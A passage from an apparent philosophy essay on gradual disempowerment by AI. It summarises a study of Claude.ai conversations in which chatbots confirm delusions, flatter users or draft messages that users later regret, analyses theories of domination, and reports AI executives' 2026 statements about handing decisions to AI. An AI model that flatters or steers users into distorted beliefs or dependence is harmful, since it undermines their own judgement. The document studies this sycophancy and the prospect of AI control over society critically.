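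### Disempowerment in real chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of disempowerment, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for such effects. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion, tell her whether she is a good person, or write every message she sends to her partner.

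One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each effect. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, over 95% differed by at most one level.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
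| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

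In the cases that went wrong, some users acted against imagined conspirators. Others sent messages the chatbot had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never return to tell it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over that period. The rise does not show that the models became worse, because more of the people leaving ratings may have been vulnerable, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, but less often than average when they had acted on the advice and there were signs of regret.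 A company that trains its chatbot to please users in the moment could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to.

None of this measures the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, and their definition deliberately excludes a person's circumstances. They note that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. The same definition would count a rich executive who believes a chatbot's flattery as disempowered, but not a courier who knows why she earns $10.13 an hour and decides for herself to keep working.

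The researchers suggest a possible link. Before AI systems independently compete with people, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without it. If those teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped applying their own values, then a growing share of important work will reflect nobody's values. Testing this would require following organisations over time and recording who makes their decisions.

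### Whether each theory covers a loss shared by everyone

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, which is subjection to illegitimate power; incapacitation, which is the loss of the ability to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions are also useful for disempowerment that no one chooses. Relative disempowerment would disenfranchise people without incapacitating them, while absolute disempowerment would do both. Whether either would also count as domination or structural injustice depends on the theory.

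If a few people keep control, Young's account applies easily, since her idea of marginalisation describes people for whom the system of labour has no use. Gourevitch's and Vrousalis's accounts of domination at work apply less well, because the owners no longer want anyone's work. An AI company may dominate someone who lives on its payments, but not because she has to take a job there.

Young's later definition of structural injustice does not easily cover a loss shared by everyone, because it requires that others gain. Wolff's reading avoids this problem by treating the definition as sufficient but not necessary. Another solution is to compare people who live at different times. Consumers and investors in the 2020s might gain from cheap AI labour, while their grandchildren lose any say in how the economy works. Everyone would lose eventually, but some would have gained first. Young's 1990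 account defines domination as exclusion from decisions, so it can apply even if nobody gains.

In Pettit's account, domination requires an agent with unchecked power. He thinks citizens control a democratic state partly because they can resist it together. If AI police could stop every protest before it began, the officials in charge would have unchecked power over everyone else, however well they used it. If the officials lost control too, the AI system making the decisions might be an agent by Pettit's definition, and an advanced one might also be aware of its power, unlike the pricing program in variant C. It could then dominate all of humanity. But the forecast does not require any single system to have that much power. If thousands of systems each do a limited job and nobody controls the combined result, they resemble the many buyers and sellers in a market, and Pettit would not call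 the result domination.

Systemic domination, in Gädeke's account, depends on norms that deny some people the standing others have. If all people lose their influence equally, no such inequality exists. Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments that come to treat human judgement as a source of error and delay. That norm would rank people below machines, but Gädeke's account concerns standing among people, so extending it to this case would require a further argument.

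Roberts attributes to Marx the view that the market dominates owners as well as workers. This account is the most natural fit for a case in which everyone loses power. It applies directly to an owner who would prefer to employ people but cannot afford to. It covers less of the argument about states, because they compete over military power as well as trade. It also still faces the objection that a market cannot decide anything.

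| Account | Loss of influence by most people | Loss by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Young's 1990 account of domination | Covered | Covered |
| Young's later definition | Covered | Only if an earlier generation gained, or on Wolff's reading |
| Pettit | Covered if the remaining few have unchecked power | Only if an AI system is an agent that knows its power |
| Gourevitch and Vrousalis | Covered while owners still need workers | Not covered |
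| Gädeke | Covered if norms deny most people equal standing | Not covered, unless standing relative to machines counts |
| Roberts | Covered | Covered as far as markets cause it |

Even if Pettit's theory of domination does not cover a loss of power by all of humanity, he could still say that an uncontrolled economy threatens humanity in the way an asteroid does, and that governments have a duty to prevent the disaster. He would only have to give up the complaint that people can make against a master.

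### A duty that gets harder to carry out

People can fulfil the shared duty in Young's social connection model only by acting together, and gradual disempowerment would weaken their ability to do that. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because officials and police officers may change sides. If strikes and protests stopped working, people would still have the duty but would lack the collective ability to fulfil it.

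Arendt held that complete powerlessness excuses people from political responsibility. People born into a world run by AI might have that excuse, but people who can still vote and organise do not. On Nussbaum's view, those who now recognise the danger and do nothing could deserve blame, even if nobody can say which action would have prevented it.

An AI company can plead, like the managers in variant B, that if it stopped alone, a rival would take its place. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for cooperation between companies and between countries to "pace" AI development. Such a call for cooperation is roughly what Young's model requires of someone who cannot solve a problem alone. But Young gave the plea of necessity less weight when it came from big brands than from small factories,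 and the leading AI companies look more like the brands. A company that cannot halt the industry can still decide which models to release and which laws to support. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits.

Most of a permanent loss would fall on people not yet born. Young relied on victims to contribute their knowledge and their strong interest in change, but these victims cannot join a campaign or say what they would accept. Others have to speak for them, and Gädeke warned that people who act on behalf of the powerless may reproduce their exclusion. Sahoo similarly worries that systems built around the values of 2026 could still govern people in 2050 who no longer share them. Keeping decisions reversible partly addresses these problems by letting later generations decide for themselves.

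### Company leaders on handing over decisions

The people who build AI argue about this future in public, which makes it less clear that nobody is choosing it. In October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged his listeners to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry shared it because they thought this future was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. In November, OpenAI published an adaptation of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his personal view.

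Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The article also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases and had suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they thought made sense to reward. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

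Leaders of rival companies had already spoken out, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern but defended letting it carry out particular tasks where it could save many lives, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him accusing his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their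 products".

All of them had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash. Their statements are still evidence that the people building AI can foresee the outcome and think it can be influenced. If it happens anyway, neither they nor governments could credibly claim that nobody had thought of it. Amodei and other AI executives met President Trump at the White House on 29 September, when some people were calling for a slowdown. In McKeown's terms, the loss would be avoidable rather than pure, at least while companies and governments still have the power to prevent it.

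This does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because people can choose every step without choosing the outcome. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks illustrates this. Driving a car is clearly a task. Advising a minister on which law to pass is a task too, and the minister still makes the decision. But if every minister follows such advice for ten years, and the officials who could have questioned it have retired, AI may be governing although nobody voted for that. Anyone who relies on the distinction therefore needs a way to monitor the combined effect of many separate tasks.

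Wang's and Altman's statements, as reported, are similarly weak because they endorse human control without naming a decision that their companies would refuse to automate. Any company's commitment to human control, including Anthropic's, is easier to assess when keeping it would go against the company's interests.

AI development is such a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and speeds up work on the next model. Amodei has said it may make sense to limit how far AI can build more powerful AI on its own. A company that accepted such a limit alone might fall behind, as an app in variant B would if it raised couriers' pay. But governments could impose the same limit on every company in their countries and negotiate with one another about companies elsewhere,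 so declining to do this would also be a choice.
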